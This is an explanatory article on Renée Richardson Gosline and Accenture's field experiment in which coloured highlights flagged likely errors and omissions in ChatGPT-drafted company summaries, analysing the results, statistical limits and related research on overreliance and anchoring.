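# Renée Richardson Gosline and Accenture's experiment on highlighting errors in AI-generated text

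## Why Gosline proposed slowing users down

Renée Richardson Gosline, a behavioural scientist at the MIT Sloan School of Management, and the consulting company Accenture ran a randomized field experiment on how people edit AI-generated text. Business researchers at Accenture turned ChatGPT drafts into company summaries. Some drafts had coloured highlights that pointed to likely errors and omissions. Gosline, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024) reported in *Nudge Users to Catch Generative AI Errors* that people with highlights missed fewer errors than people without them and caught far more omissions (54% in the most successful group, against 17% without highlights). Highlighting only errors and omissions did not add a statistically significant amount of time.

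The experiment tests the use of friction, which here means anything in a process that slows a user or demands extra thought. Designers of digital products mostly try to remove it, but Gosline wants companies to put some back at chosen points so that people think before they accept an AI output. She calls this beneficial friction, and also speaks of targeted friction and speed bumps. MIT Sloan's *What is beneficial friction?* is a short dictionary entry that defines the term for managers.

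Highlighting is a mild form of friction. It is a nudge, meaning that it steers behaviour by changing how a choice is presented, without forbidding any option. Participants could ignore the highlights and keep as much or as little of the draft as they liked. Gosline and her co-authors compared three levels of friction, which they label no, medium and full. The control group saw the ChatGPT text without highlights. The error-and-omission group saw highlights on likely errors and on omissions, meaning information that the prompt contained or asked for but that was missing from the AI's text. The full-highlighting group also saw highlights on text that was likely correct.

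Gosline is a senior lecturer and research scientist at MIT Sloan and heads the Human-First AI Group at MIT's Initiative on the Digital Economy. She came to AI from marketing. According to her MIT Sloan faculty page, *Renee Richardson Gosline*, she worked for LVMH Moët Hennessy and the advertising agency Leo Burnett before her academic career, and she has run experiments on placebo effects, trust in algorithms, and how consumers tell real products from fakes.

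Gosline wrote the article with six other people. Haiwen Li was a doctoral candidate at MIT. Yunhao Zhang, then a postdoctoral fellow at the Psychology of Technology Institute, had already written two MIT Sloan working papers with Gosline. One was about when people abandon an AI after seeing it make a mistake, and the other was about how people judge creative content from AI and from human experts. The other four worked for Accenture. Paul Daugherty was its chief technology and innovation officer, Arnab Chakraborty was its global lead for responsible AI, and Philippe Roussiere and Patrick Connolly held research posts.

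### The weak point of human review

Language models write fluently even when they get the facts wrong. Gosline and her co-authors complain that interfaces like ChatGPT's present errors confidently and don't warn users of the model's limits. Omissions are arguably harder to spot than false statements, which are at least on the page to check. To notice an omission, the reader has to compare the draft with the prompt.

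Companies usually try to catch AI errors by keeping a human in the loop, meaning that a person reviews an AI system's output before anyone uses it. This works only if the reviewer notices the errors, and two habits get in the way. Anchoring is staying close to the first answer or draft one sees, and overreliance is accepting an AI output that is wrong. Anchoring on a draft that is right isn't overreliance, since it saves time and does no harm.

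*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI advice in pathology, shows how strongly an AI's answer can pull even specialists towards it. Experts made an estimate alone and then again after seeing an AI recommendation, and the study measured how far the second estimate moved towards the AI's. On a scale from 0 (the expert ignored the advice) to 1 (the expert adopted it outright), the mean was 0.51, and anchoring grew stronger under time pressure. Those experts had formed their own view first, whereas Accenture's researchers got the ChatGPT draft at the start of the job and had no earlier answer to weigh against it.

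A third difficulty, according to Gosline, is that people overrate their own ability to spot errors. She told Stackpole, in the MIT Sloan article *To help improve the accuracy of generative AI, add speed bumps*, that a human in the loop is "not enough" for generative AI, and she warned against individual-level solutions to structural problems. Highlighting is a structural solution because it changes what employees see on the screen instead of relying on each of them to be careful.

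Highlighting also requires software or a person to decide which passages to flag as doubtful. Either can miss errors or flag correct text, so a company that adds highlights still has to work out how much its reviewers should trust them.

### Good and bad friction

Gosline made the general case for friction in "Why AI Customer Journeys Need More Friction", which Harvard Business Review published on June 9, 2022, before ChatGPT came out that November. In a later interview, UNSW BusinessThink's *In praise of friction*, she traced the idea to early motherhood, when she noticed that conveniences such as a phone that recognised her face and a monitor that listened for her baby's cries were changing how she behaved. Irving Wladawsky-Berger, who blogs on technology and innovation, quotes the article at length, and MIT Sloan Executive Education's *Why you should consider good friction in your customer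 journeys* summarises it for managers.

In her 2022 article, which is about customers rather than employees, Gosline questions a common belief among marketers that friction is the same thing as customers' pain points and that companies gain by removing it, lately with AI. She agrees that removing friction often helps, for example in the tax code, health care systems and voter registration. But when companies use AI to do it, she sees threats to privacy, algorithms that repeat and amplify bias, and companies that don't ask whether an algorithm should be making the decision at all.

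Gosline also does not expect people to correct for this unaided. Some people distrust algorithms, but others assume that a machine is more neutral and accurate than a person, even after learning of its errors. Even in medicine, college admissions and the courts, where people tend to dislike algorithmic decisions, a biased decision-maker can look less responsible for the outcome if AI was involved. Human reviewers who can shift some of the blame to the software therefore have less reason to check its output carefully.

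Gosline distinguishes good friction from bad by its effect on a person's control over the outcome. Good friction helps people make a better choice when they interact with a system, while bad friction uses obstacles to take control from them. Her example of bad friction is WhatsApp, where users who refused new terms of service met so many obstacles that the app became almost unusable. One sign of it, she writes, is a contract that is easy to enter and hard to leave, which she likens to a lobster trap. The amount of delay doesn't distinguish the two kinds, since a cookie notice that offers a real choice takes time, as does a cancellation page that hides the button.

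She proposes a friction audit to find out which kind a company has. The company maps the points where people deal with its AI, looks for places where harm could occur, and considers how more or less friction would change the process at each. It then tests the changes experimentally. She insists on this testing and recommends small trials with precise variables and hypotheses from staff outside the data science team. She says companies should expect many of the trials to fail.

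If good friction is defined as friction that helps people choose, the advice to add it is true by definition but doesn't tell anyone what to add. It can be tested only when someone specifies a touch point, a change and an outcome to measure. The Accenture experiment did this by adding coloured highlights when a draft appeared and comparing the errors users caught with the time they spent.

In the 2022 article, Gosline judged friction by whether it protected the customer's agency. She was worried about consent, and about nudges that become manipulation when companies use them carelessly. By 2024, in the experiment, she was judging friction by the accuracy of employees' work and the time it took. Those criteria are narrower and easier to measure, but a good result on them provides little evidence about the cookie notices and lobster traps she started with.

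Gosline had been giving talks titled "In Praise of Friction" since at least 2022, and her forthcoming book has the same title. According to Columbia Business School's *In Praise of Friction for AI Customer Experiences* (2022), she told a conference that year that she meant friction in the neutral sense used in physics, where it is neither good nor bad and nothing can accelerate without it. Other researchers have taken a similar position. *Exploring a Behavioral Model of “Positive Friction” in Human-AI Interaction* (2024) proposes a way to diagnose where friction might help, both for people who use AI and for the teams that build it.

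### System 1, System 2 and the comparison with accuracy nudges

Gosline uses the work of the psychologist Daniel Kahneman to explain why a pause should help. In his 2011 book *Thinking, Fast and Slow*, Kahneman divided thinking into System 1, which is fast, intuitive and automatic, and System 2, which is slow, deliberate and effortful. People use System 1 to recognise a face and System 2 to compare two mortgage offers.

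People normally use System 2 to write and edit. Gosline told Stackpole she worries that AI tools turn these tasks into System 1 processes, because a finished draft is easy to accept after a quick glance. A highlight should engage System 2 by making the reader stop, recall what the colour means and decide what to do about the passage. Gosline and colleagues compare this to accuracy nudges in misinformation research, where psychologists prompt people to consider whether a headline is true before they decide whether to share it. When the prompt works, it does so by bringing accuracy to mind at the right moment.

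Highlights differ from accuracy nudges, which don't tell people which headlines are false. A highlight gives readers a reason to slow down, but it also shows them which sentence is suspect, and they could act on that information without thinking any harder than before. In *Nudging students to fact-check GenAI outputs*, Nguyen and Lee (2026) divide nudges of this sort into those that work through quick shortcuts and those that call for careful reasoning. Highlighting could plausibly belong to the first group.

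If highlights worked by prompting slow thinking, one would expect participants to take longer, but the error-and-omission group did not clearly do so. Those participants may have thought harder and saved time elsewhere, or they may simply have checked the highlighted passages. Which of these happened may not matter much to a company as long as the detector is good, but it matters a great deal when the detector misses an error, because only a reader who has become more careful in general will catch it.

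A cleaner test of the slow-thinking idea would make people pause without telling them where to look. Gosline's newer field experiments with Commonwealth Bank of Australia come closer to this by requiring people to explain why they are following an AI recommendation before they act on it, a step her team calls a playback. The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *2026 Annual Conference* (2026), a report on an April 2026 meeting, states that playbacks reduced uncritical reliance and added little time, but it gives no effect sizes.

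### Publication record and interests

Gosline first presented the Accenture findings to managers. She discussed them with Abbie Lundberg, editor in chief of MIT Sloan Management Review, in the magazine's video *Want Better GenAI Results?*, from the first half of 2024. The magazine promised an article for later that spring. The article came out in 2024, although some accounts say 2023. Skillsoft, a training company, dates the copy in its library to 2024, and the file name of the illustration on the magazine's page points to the Summer 2024 issue and a May upload. The magazine also reprinted the full text in its LinkedIn newsletter.

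Chakraborty, one of the Accenture authors and by then the company's chief responsible AI officer, followed with a commentary in Fortune on September 4, 2024, titled *Enhancing AI accuracy by nudging users to catch generative AI errors* (Chakraborty, 2024). A note above the text discloses that Accenture sponsors three Fortune products, so the commentary is best read as the company's own account. It is still useful because it gives the number of participants, 140, which the magazine article leaves out.

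Stackpole's undated piece for MIT Sloan differs from the magazine article on one important point. She writes that participants used generative AI to create their summaries, but they received ready-made ChatGPT text along with the prompts used to generate it. UNSW BusinessThink is even less precise, describing "small delays or prompts" where the magazine article describes coloured highlights. The magazine article is the source to follow on the experiment's design.

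Accenture had a stake in the outcome. It developed the highlighting tool at its innovation centre, The Dock, employed the participants, and supplied four of the seven authors. Gosline's own interests are less direct. She has a forthcoming book on friction, and Analysis Group, a consultancy that offers her services as an expert, mentions in its profile *Renée Richardson Gosline* that she has consulted for companies.

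These concerns don't make the result wrong, and they would matter less if outsiders could check the analysis. But Gosline and Accenture appear to have published no working paper, preregistration or dataset for the experiment. Her working papers with Zhang concern other studies. In 2026, the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy still linked to the magazine article when it pointed readers of its conference report to her research. The article takes about seven minutes to read and omits the size of each group, the number of errors in the drafts and the margins of error for its percentages.

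## How the experiment with Accenture was set up

The 140 participants each had 70 hours to write two executive summaries of company profiles (Task 1 and Task 2). They worked from the ready-made ChatGPT text and its prompts, and they could look up and cite any other available source.

The 70-hour time limit was generous. In the magazine article, Chakraborty and colleagues (seven authors, including Gosline) estimate that such a task takes one to two hours without generative AI, so nobody had to accept a draft for lack of time. Reviewers on a tight deadline might do worse, because time pressure strengthened anchoring in the pathology study. The long window also makes working time harder to measure, because people can leave a draft open and return to it the next day. Chakraborty and colleagues don't explain whether software recorded the time or participants reported it.

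The researchers measured errors, omissions, time and how closely each finished summary resembled the ChatGPT draft. In a follow-up survey, they asked participants whether they had become more aware of the errors to look for, and whether they trusted language models and were willing to use them.

### The people and the task

The participants were used to writing about companies. This makes the experiment more useful to an employer than a test on students would be, because professionals know which sources to consult and have some reason to care about what they submit. But it also limits the result to people with those skills. A new hire who sees a doubtful revenue figure highlighted may not know where to find the correct one.

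All the participants worked for Accenture, so they presumably had similar training and access to the same databases. This removes some of the differences that could distort a comparison between groups. But a company with less experienced researchers or poorer databases might not get the same benefit. The participants also knew that Accenture might build the tool, which may have led some of them to pay more attention to the highlights.

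Using two tasks let the researchers see whether an effect appeared more than once. However, a difference in its size between the tasks is hard to interpret, because Task 2 may have contained harder errors, or participants may have learned from Task 1 or grown tired. Having half of the participants start with Task 2 would help to separate these explanations, but the researchers don't mention doing so. Both tasks were of the same type, so the experiment provides no direct evidence about contracts, computer code or customer emails.

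The researchers supplied the drafts, so they knew in advance which errors were there to find. If participants had written their own prompts, some would have got better text than others, and a person who submitted few errors might just have been lucky with ChatGPT. But this means the experiment leaves out everything people do before they have a draft, such as rewriting a prompt or asking ChatGPT to try again. People who have written a prompt may also remember what they asked for, and notice more easily when part of it is missing from the text.

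This gap between the experiment and ordinary use may be smaller than it looks. In an experiment with consultants at BCG, the participants operated the AI themselves, but most just pasted in the questions they had received, according to Big Think. People who prompt like that probably don't know their prompt much better than Accenture's researchers knew theirs. In a writing experiment by the economists Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang, most participants didn't edit the AI's text.

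Everyone in the Accenture experiment started from a ChatGPT draft, so the results don't show whether reviewing a highlighted draft leads to a better summary than writing one from scratch. They also don't show whether better prompts would have prevented the errors, because the researchers did not compare different prompts.

### What each group saw

The researchers randomly assigned participants to the three groups, so careful and experienced people were about equally likely to end up in any group. A large difference between the groups therefore most likely comes from what they saw on the screen. An even split would put about 47 people in each group, which is enough to detect large effects but can easily miss small ones.

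Purple marked terms that matched the prompt, internal databases or public sources, and so were likely correct. Orange marked statements that might be untrue and that participants should consider removing or replacing. Material from the prompt that the draft had omitted appeared in blue below it. All other text had no highlighting.

The error-and-omission group saw orange and blue, and the full-highlighting group saw purple as well.

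Purple is weaker evidence than "likely correct" suggests, because a match between terms doesn't verify the statement that contains them. If a prompt gives the wrong founding year and ChatGPT repeats it, the years match. Blue depends on a comparison with the prompt, so it can't flag an important fact that the prompt never mentioned, such as a lawsuit against the company.

An invented example shows how the same draft would look to each group. Suppose a prompt asks ChatGPT for a profile of Tarnwick Foods, a frozen-food maker in Leeds, that includes its purchase of a Dutch bakery business. ChatGPT writes: "Tarnwick Foods is a frozen-food maker based in Leeds. Its revenue in 2022 was £480 million. Its chief executive is Maria Lund. It employs 9,000 people." The first two sentences are correct, but Lund has left the company, and it has only 3,900 employees. The draft also leaves out the bakery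 purchase. The researchers highlight the error about Lund and deliberately leave the one about employees unhighlighted.

| Invented content | Accuracy | Control group | Error-and-omission group | Full-highlighting group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen-food maker based in Leeds | Correct | Plain | Plain | Purple |
| Revenue of £480 million in 2022 | Correct | Plain | Plain | Purple |
| Maria Lund is chief executive | Wrong | Plain | Orange | Orange |
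| 9,000 employees | Wrong | Plain | Plain | Plain |
| Purchase of the Dutch bakery business | Missing from the draft | Not shown | Blue, below the draft | Blue, below the draft |

The control group also had the prompt, so they could still notice that the bakery purchase was missing. The other two groups would see the omission listed and only have to decide whether to add the purchase.

A highlight's usefulness also depends on how much text it covers. Readers learn more from an orange mark on Lund's name than from one on a long sentence that contains several facts. Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *SpanUQ*, a paper mostly by researchers at Amazon, argue for judging each piece of information separately. In their example, a sentence about Marie Curie gives the wrong year for her Nobel Prize. The year gets an uncertainty score of 0.81 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the words "Polish physicist"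 get 0.08. The highlights in Accenture's experiment may have been that narrow or much broader, as the magazine article doesn't give their length.

### The hypothetical tool

Published descriptions of the tool differ. Early in the magazine article, Chakraborty and colleagues write that they gave participants a tool developed at The Dock. Later, they write that they told participants the highlights belonged to a hypothetical tool that Accenture could develop. Chakraborty also calls it hypothetical in Fortune, but Stackpole writes that participants used an experimental tool.

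These accounts are compatible if The Dock had designed the highlighting but had not built software that could find the errors by itself. Chakraborty and colleagues say the tool would ideally use language-processing techniques and an AI model to check every output against a "predefined source of truth", meaning information that the company had chosen in advance to treat as correct. For the experiment, they produced the highlights using both algorithmic and human input, but they don't report how much of the work people did.

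The experiment therefore tested how people respond to highlights, not whether a detector can place them correctly. Studying the response first makes sense. If participants had done badly with an unreliable detector, the researchers would have struggled to tell whether people had ignored good highlights or followed bad ones. Preparing the highlights in advance mostly avoids this problem.

It also means participants may have had better highlights than a working product would give them. A real detector will sometimes highlight a correct statement in orange, and Gosline and her coauthors don't mention including any false alarms. People who have wasted time on several of them may start to ignore orange highlights altogether. Two tasks would probably be too few to show this effect even if the drafts had contained false alarms.

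What the researchers told participants may also have affected how they behaved. People might trust a hypothetical tool less than a finished product and check its highlights more carefully. They might also guess that the study was about the colours and pay more attention to them than they would at work.

### The errors without highlights

The researchers deliberately left some errors unhighlighted, and they call these attention-check errors. The term comes from surveys, where an attention check is a question that reveals whether respondents are reading carefully.

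These errors could help settle whether highlights make people more careful in general or only lead them to the marked passages. If highlights make people more careful in general, participants who see orange marks should catch more of the plain errors than the control group does. Otherwise, they should do no better, and they could even do worse, because a draft with a few orange marks looks as if someone has already checked it. In the Tarnwick example, a participant might replace Lund's name, add the bakery purchase and submit the figure of 9,000 employees without checking it. The magazine article gives no separate result for the plain errors.

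For this purpose, the error-and-omission group is easier to compare with the control group than the full-highlighting group is. The error-and-omission group could infer from plain text only that nobody had flagged a problem. The full-highlighting group could also infer that the text had not matched the prompt or any of the sources. In the Tarnwick example, the number of employees is the only statement without a colour, so an alert reader might check it. A longer draft would probably contain plenty of harmless plain text, which would weaken the clue.

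### More highlighting and a different kind of highlighting

The labels no, medium and full friction match the increase in the number of colours from group to group. They don't show that purple also gave the full-highlighting group a different kind of information. Orange and blue prompt the reader to do something about the draft, while purple suggests that a passage can be left alone. Eastwood's summary for MIT Sloan, *Making generative AI work in the enterprise*, describes the purple marks as nudges too, but ones that "noted correct passages".

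Haiwen Li, who co-wrote the Accenture article, ran a separate experiment in which nearly 5,000 US adults judged answers to search queries. According to the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, references made people trust an answer more, whether or not the references were accurate. Colour-coded signs of low confidence made them trust it less.

Reassuring highlights can also speed people up. *HoT* (2025) tested highlights that link an AI's answer to supporting facts in the question, so they are more like purple than orange. People with these highlights spent nearly 25% less time checking answers. They were better at confirming correct answers (84% accuracy, against 79% without highlights) but worse at recognising wrong ones. Such highlights don't always save time, since Accenture's full-highlighting group took longer than the control group. Still, "full friction" is a misleading name for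 that condition if purple made participants less suspicious of some passages while the extra colour gave them more to read.

Different ways of marking doubt can have different effects, and more detailed marks don't necessarily make people check more. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) compared several ways of showing people how uncertain an AI was about its answer. Marks on individual tokens (words or parts of words) made people agree with the AI more often. Marks on the relations stated in an answer did not increase agreement, but people who saw them clicked on fewer links and searched the web less.

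If the full-highlighting group did better or worse than the error-and-omission group, the cause could be the amount of highlighting, the reassuring meaning of purple, or both. A fourth group that saw only purple would help to separate these two causes, as would a group that saw a third colour with no reassuring meaning.

The comparison between the control group and the error-and-omission group avoids the problem with purple but has a smaller problem. Some of the benefit might come from the general warning that the draft was unreliable, which a company could give in a single line above the text without a detector. To test this, the researchers would have needed a group that saw the warning but no highlights.

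## Errors caught, time taken and what users believed

Chakraborty and colleagues published these figures for the three groups:

| Measure | Control group | Error-and-omission group | Full-highlighting group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors missed, Task 1 | 31% more than the groups with highlights | No separate figure | No separate figure |
| Errors missed, Task 2 | 10% more than the groups with highlights | No separate figure | No separate figure |
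| Omissions detected | 17% | 54% | 48% |
| Extra time, Task 1 | Baseline | No figure; not statistically significant | 43% |
| Extra time, Task 2 | Baseline | No figure; not statistically significant | 61% |

### How much accuracy improved

The error figures show how much worse the control group did, so the reduction from highlighting has to be calculated separately. If "31% more" is a relative difference, people without highlights missed 131 errors for every 100 missed by people with highlights, which means highlighting cut missed errors by about 24%. In Task 2, the same calculation goes from 110 to 100, a cut of about 9%.

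The figures could also be percentage points, which would make the effect much larger. If the control group missed half the errors in Task 1, people with highlights would have missed 38% of them if the figures are relative, but only 19% if they are percentage points. Chakraborty and colleagues don't specify which they mean. "31% more" normally describes a relative difference, so 24% fewer missed errors is the safer figure.

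The magazine article doesn't give the number of errors people missed in the first place, which a company would also want to know. A 24% cut means reviewers catch about 19 more errors in every 100 if they had been missing 80, but only about two more if they had been missing 10.

It's also unclear whether the totals include errors the researchers didn't highlight. If they do, the totals may understate how well highlighting worked on the errors it covered. Suppose a draft has ten errors, six that the orange highlights cover and four that they don't, and the control group misses half of each kind, or five in all. People with highlights would miss 3.8 in all. If two of those are errors without highlights, the other 1.8 are highlighted ones, about 40% fewer than the three the control group missed.

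The results for omissions include a base rate but no breakdown by task. The control group missed 83% of omissions, the full-highlighting group 52% and the error-and-omission group 46%. The error-and-omission group missed about 45% fewer than the control group, a bigger improvement than for errors in either task. One likely reason is that the blue text supplied the missing material, whereas an orange mark left the reader to find the correct fact.

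Even the best group missed 46 in 100 omissions, which is odd because the missing material was listed below the draft. Some participants may not have read the list, and others may have decided that an item didn't belong in an executive summary. Chakraborty and colleagues don't explain what counted as detecting an omission. If participants had to add the item to the summary, some of the omissions counted as missed may have been editorial choices.

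The control group's 17% is lower than the rates in an experiment by Biro and colleagues, in which physicians reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), a paper on AI-written clinical notes, reports that the physicians caught about a quarter to a third of the omissions and roughly the same share of the factual errors. The tasks are too different for a close comparison, but the physicians' results cast some doubt on the idea that people find omissions harder to spot than false statements.

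Chakraborty and colleagues report no significance tests for errors or omissions. If each group had about 47 people and, in the worst case, each person had only one omission to find, the 37-point gap between the control group and the error-and-omission group would have a margin of error of roughly 18 points either way. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain that gap. The six-point gap between the two highlighted groups would have a margin of roughly 20 points, so it is little evidence that leaving out purple helped people find omissions.

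### How much time highlighting took

The full-highlighting group's extra time was statistically significant. The delay was larger in Task 2 (61%) than in Task 1 (43%), even though highlighting reduced missed errors less in Task 2.

The article doesn't give the control group's working time, so readers can't convert these percentages into minutes. Chakraborty and colleagues call the trade-off acceptable based on an estimate that each task takes one to two hours without generative AI, but whether full highlighting still saves time depends on how long the control group took. If a summary takes an hour to write without AI, a review that takes 61% longer than the control group's saves time only if the control group needed less than about 37 minutes. If it takes two hours, the limit is about 75 minutes.

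The article reports that the average difference in time for the error-and-omission group was not statistically significant, but doesn't give its size or direction. Other descriptions of the experiment present this result less carefully. The abstract in the magazine's online shop promises better checking "without sacrificing efficiency", and the page for MIT Sloan Management Review's video has "without sacrificing speed". Wladawsky-Berger (2024), listing the takeaways from Gosline's keynote at an MIT conference that year, writes that friction can improve accuracy "without sacrificing time".

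These phrases treat a non-significant result as proof of no delay. A standard significance test measures how surprising the data would be if highlighting made no difference to time. Such a test can provide evidence against "no difference" but never for it, as Halsey (2025) explains in *Saying ‘no’ with confidence*. A non-significant result may mean that there is no effect, or that the experiment was too small or too noisy to detect one, according to *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for*. *Nonsignificance misinterpreted as an effect’s absence in psychology* adds that a larger sample would very often have made the same effect significant.

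### How large a delay could go unseen

The following calculation is only an illustration, since Accenture and MIT have not published the spread of working times. Assume again that each group had about 47 people, and take a standard two-sided test at the 5% level. Researchers usually want 80% power, meaning that the test would detect a real effect in four out of five repetitions of the experiment. The smallest difference that reaches this level is about

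(1.96 + 0.84) × √(2/47) ≈ 0.58 standard deviations.

The standard deviation measures how widely individual times spread around the mean. If it were half the mean, 0.58 standard deviations would be a slowdown of about 29%, or nearly 12 minutes on a review that normally takes 40 minutes, and the experiment could easily miss a smaller slowdown.

In Welzel and Vincent's *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026), 47 people wrote two short texts about an O. Henry story, one with an AI suggestion and one without. The standard deviation of their writing times was between 55% and 66% of the mean, higher than the 50% assumed above. People with a suggestion took 20% longer on one task and 28% longer on the other, but neither difference was statistically significant. If times in the Accenture experiment varied as much, the smallest slowdown it could reliably detect would be between 32% and 38%.

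A confidence interval would have been more informative. With a standard deviation of half the mean, it would extend about 20 percentage points either side of the observed difference, so an observed slowdown of 10% would be compatible with anything from a 10% speedup to a 30% slowdown. Halsey also recommends equivalence testing, in which researchers decide in advance how large a difference would matter, then test whether they can rule it out. To show that highlighting changes working time by less than 10%, an experiment would need roughly 430 people per group, even if the true difference were zero.

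The experiment makes a very large delay in the error-and-omission group unlikely, because it detected delays of 43% and 61% in the full-highlighting group. But the two highlighted groups may have differed less than the contrast between "significant" and "not significant" suggests. If one group took 43% longer than the control group and the other took 25% longer, only the first difference might be significant. The article reports no direct test of the difference between the two groups. Stackpole writes that the researchers found an "optimal balance" in the medium condition, while Chakraborty writes more cautiously in Fortune that it "seemed to strike the right balance".

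### Friction or a search aid

Gosline and her co-authors expected highlights to slow people down and make them think more deliberately. Other research gives this some support. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) cites several studies for the claim that an extra click or a disclaimer can slow users at critical points and reduce their reliance on AI. Zana Buçinca and colleagues found that people relied less on wrong AI advice when the interface made them think before accepting it, although they tended to dislike the designs that worked best. The full-highlighting group's results also fit the explanation, since that group took longer than the control group and caught more errors.

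The same results fit a simpler explanation, in which highlights removed friction from checking by showing people where to look. Without highlights, a careful reviewer has to check every sentence and compare the whole draft with the prompt, whereas highlights let the reviewer start with a few marked passages and a list of what is missing. Welzel and Vincent describe work by Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues which found that people rely less on an AI's answer when checking it takes less effort than doing the task themselves.

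The pattern across the groups fits the search-aid explanation somewhat better. Detection improved most for omissions, where the highlighting spared readers the most searching. If slowing down were what mattered, the full-highlighting group should have found the most omissions, since it took significantly longer than the control group. It found slightly fewer than the error-and-omission group, though that gap could be chance.

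Friction that doesn't point to errors has worked less well in writing tasks. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) gave 214 people five writing tasks, each with an AI's plan and a draft based on it. Three of the plans contained a planted error. Before giving their final judgment, some participants had to identify an assumption behind the plan, others had to consider what would happen if a key step changed, and a third group had to do both. A control group only clicked "Proceed".

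None of these prompts differed significantly from the "Proceed" button in accuracy or overreliance after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons. The assumptions prompt did better than the what-if prompt on both measures. But in a further analysis that adjusted for the task and participants' traits, the assumptions prompt was associated with lower odds of accurate feedback than no prompt. Each group had between 45 and 60 people, so these null results need the same caution as Accenture's timings and don't rule out a modest benefit from making people stop and think.

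Both explanations could be partly right, and a result for the unhighlighted errors would help distinguish between them. Until someone publishes that result, the experiment supports showing people where a draft may be wrong, but provides much less support for other kinds of speed bump. Gosline's examples of useful friction in her keynote included a pop-up warning that a chatbot's answer may contain errors, but the experiment didn't test such a warning.

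### Whether users were overconfident

In the follow-up survey, participants rated a statement that they were "more aware of the types of errors to look for" in their work with generative AI. The three groups gave nearly the same answers, even though those with highlights had caught more errors. Chakraborty and colleagues conclude that users "may overestimate" their ability to find AI errors. Chakraborty states this more firmly in Fortune, writing that participants "continued to overestimate" it. Gosline told Stackpole that people with speed bumps were no more likely to report that these had made them more accurate, which she said suggests an overconfidence bias.

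The best argument for this conclusion is that groups with the same belief about their ability but different results can't all be right. Research on other tasks also shows that people misjudge how they work with AI. In *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026), people expected to use AI on 33% of a set of tasks, but the actual rate was 47%, and the study found no evidence that AI saved them time or effort. *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026) cites research in which relying on external systems inflated people's sense of their own knowledge.

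But the survey statement was about whether participants had become more aware of types of error. It doesn't measure overconfidence, which is the gap between how well people think they did and how well they did. Participants who followed the orange marks could have caught more errors and truthfully reported no gain in awareness, just as someone can fix a misspelling that a spellchecker underlined without learning anything about spelling.

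Equal answers also don't show how much people agreed with the statement. If most people in every group disagreed with it, they were being modest. If people with highlights didn't notice that they had improved, they underestimated the help they received. Gosline similarly said in an interview with UNSW BusinessThink that people often don't recognise when friction has improved their performance.

A better test would ask participants how many errors they thought they had caught and compare their answers with the true number. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) did something similar, asking 704 people to predict their scores on a six-question test. On average, participants in every condition underestimated their scores, by 0.93 questions in the group without AI and 0.53 in the group that had AI without any added feedback. Solving test questions is different from reviewing a draft, but the result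 is a reason for researchers to measure overconfidence rather than assume it.

Highlighting also had no significant effect on participants' trust in language models or their willingness to use them. This is mildly reassuring for a company that worries about putting employees off its AI tools. It fits less well with the researchers' suggestion that highlights could help users match their trust to the AI's reliability. If participants had trusted language models too much, one might expect highlighted errors to lower that trust. They may have learned to doubt particular sentences without changing their general opinion of the technology, or their trust may have changed too little for the experiment to detect.

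### Whether people anchored on the draft

The participants' final texts were between 60% and 80% identical to ChatGPT's, according to similarity scores from language-processing software. Chakraborty and colleagues take this as a sign of anchoring. They point out that participants stayed close to the draft even though the instructions described it as only an input to their own writing. The 70-hour limit also left them plenty of time to rewrite it.

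Some anchoring is very likely, but it wasn't necessarily harmful, because a good editor also keeps most of a good draft. The Tarnwick Foods draft from the invented example has 26 words, and correcting the chief executive's name and the number of employees changes three of them. If the editor then adds "It owns a Dutch bakery business" to repair the omission, every known problem is fixed, and 23 of the text's 32 words still come unchanged from ChatGPT. That is 72%, in the middle of the range that Chakraborty and colleagues report.

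The experiment also had no group that wrote without AI, so the similarity scores have no baseline. Some similarity would occur even without AI, because two people who summarise the same company will both use its name, products and revenue. Welzel and Vincent established a baseline by comparing every text with the AI's suggestion, including texts by people who had never seen it. On a measure of similarity in meaning, where identical texts score 1, texts by those people scored 0.64. Texts by people who had seen the suggestion scored 0.68, and the difference was not statistically significant.

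Other measures in the same experiment did show an influence. The share of distinct words in common with the AI's suggestion rose from 9.3% to 10.8%, a borderline result, and similarity in sentence structure and sentiment also rose. If Accenture's 60% to 80% measures shared wording, the low overlap in words here suggests it would be far above any baseline. If the software measured meaning instead, much of the similarity could come from the shared subject. Chakraborty and colleagues call the texts "lexically very similar", which suggests they measured wording, but they don't name the measure.

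They acknowledge that anchoring can help when the AI's text is good and the writer is prone to error. Finding out whether it hurt Accenture's researchers would require checking how often people kept the sentences that were wrong. The overall similarity score also includes correct sentences, which people had every reason to keep, and the article doesn't report whether the score differed between the groups.

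## Using error highlighting in a company's AI tools

### Where to add friction

In Stackpole's article, Gosline and Accenture recommend that a company first work out how well it can comply with AI standards and regulations. It should then assess each AI system and add friction only where the risk warrants it. Chakraborty says healthcare, finance and legal services in particular need thorough review. He also warns that overly burdensome checks can cancel out the benefit of using AI.

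Accenture's own example is a screening procedure for AI projects. Anyone starting a project must answer four questions that help determine its risk level, and higher-risk projects automatically go through extra oversight. Chakraborty told Stackpole that the procedure creates trust and shows that friction has a net benefit, but the article doesn't list the questions or give figures on problems caught or time lost. Unlike highlighting, which sorts sentences, the screening sorts whole projects, so a low-risk project can still produce a draft with a wrong revenue figure.

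This screening is the only example Stackpole gives of Accenture using beneficial friction in its own business. Chakraborty still called the highlighting tool hypothetical in September 2024, and neither of them reports whether Accenture later deployed it.

A rough calculation can show whether highlighting is worthwhile for a given type of document. If highlights add six minutes to each review and lead reviewers to catch one more error in every ten documents, each extra error caught takes an hour of staff time. That is time well spent if the error is in a loan agreement, but probably too much for one in an internal memo.

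Gosline also wants friction when people write the prompt. Chakraborty and colleagues base this advice on anchoring. If people stay close to the AI's draft, a better draft should lead to a better final text. That is plausible, but their experiment didn't test it.

### What to show reviewers

The Accenture results support marking only errors and omissions, because the full-highlighting group took much longer and found no more omissions. Other experiments give less clear results on reassuring colours such as purple.

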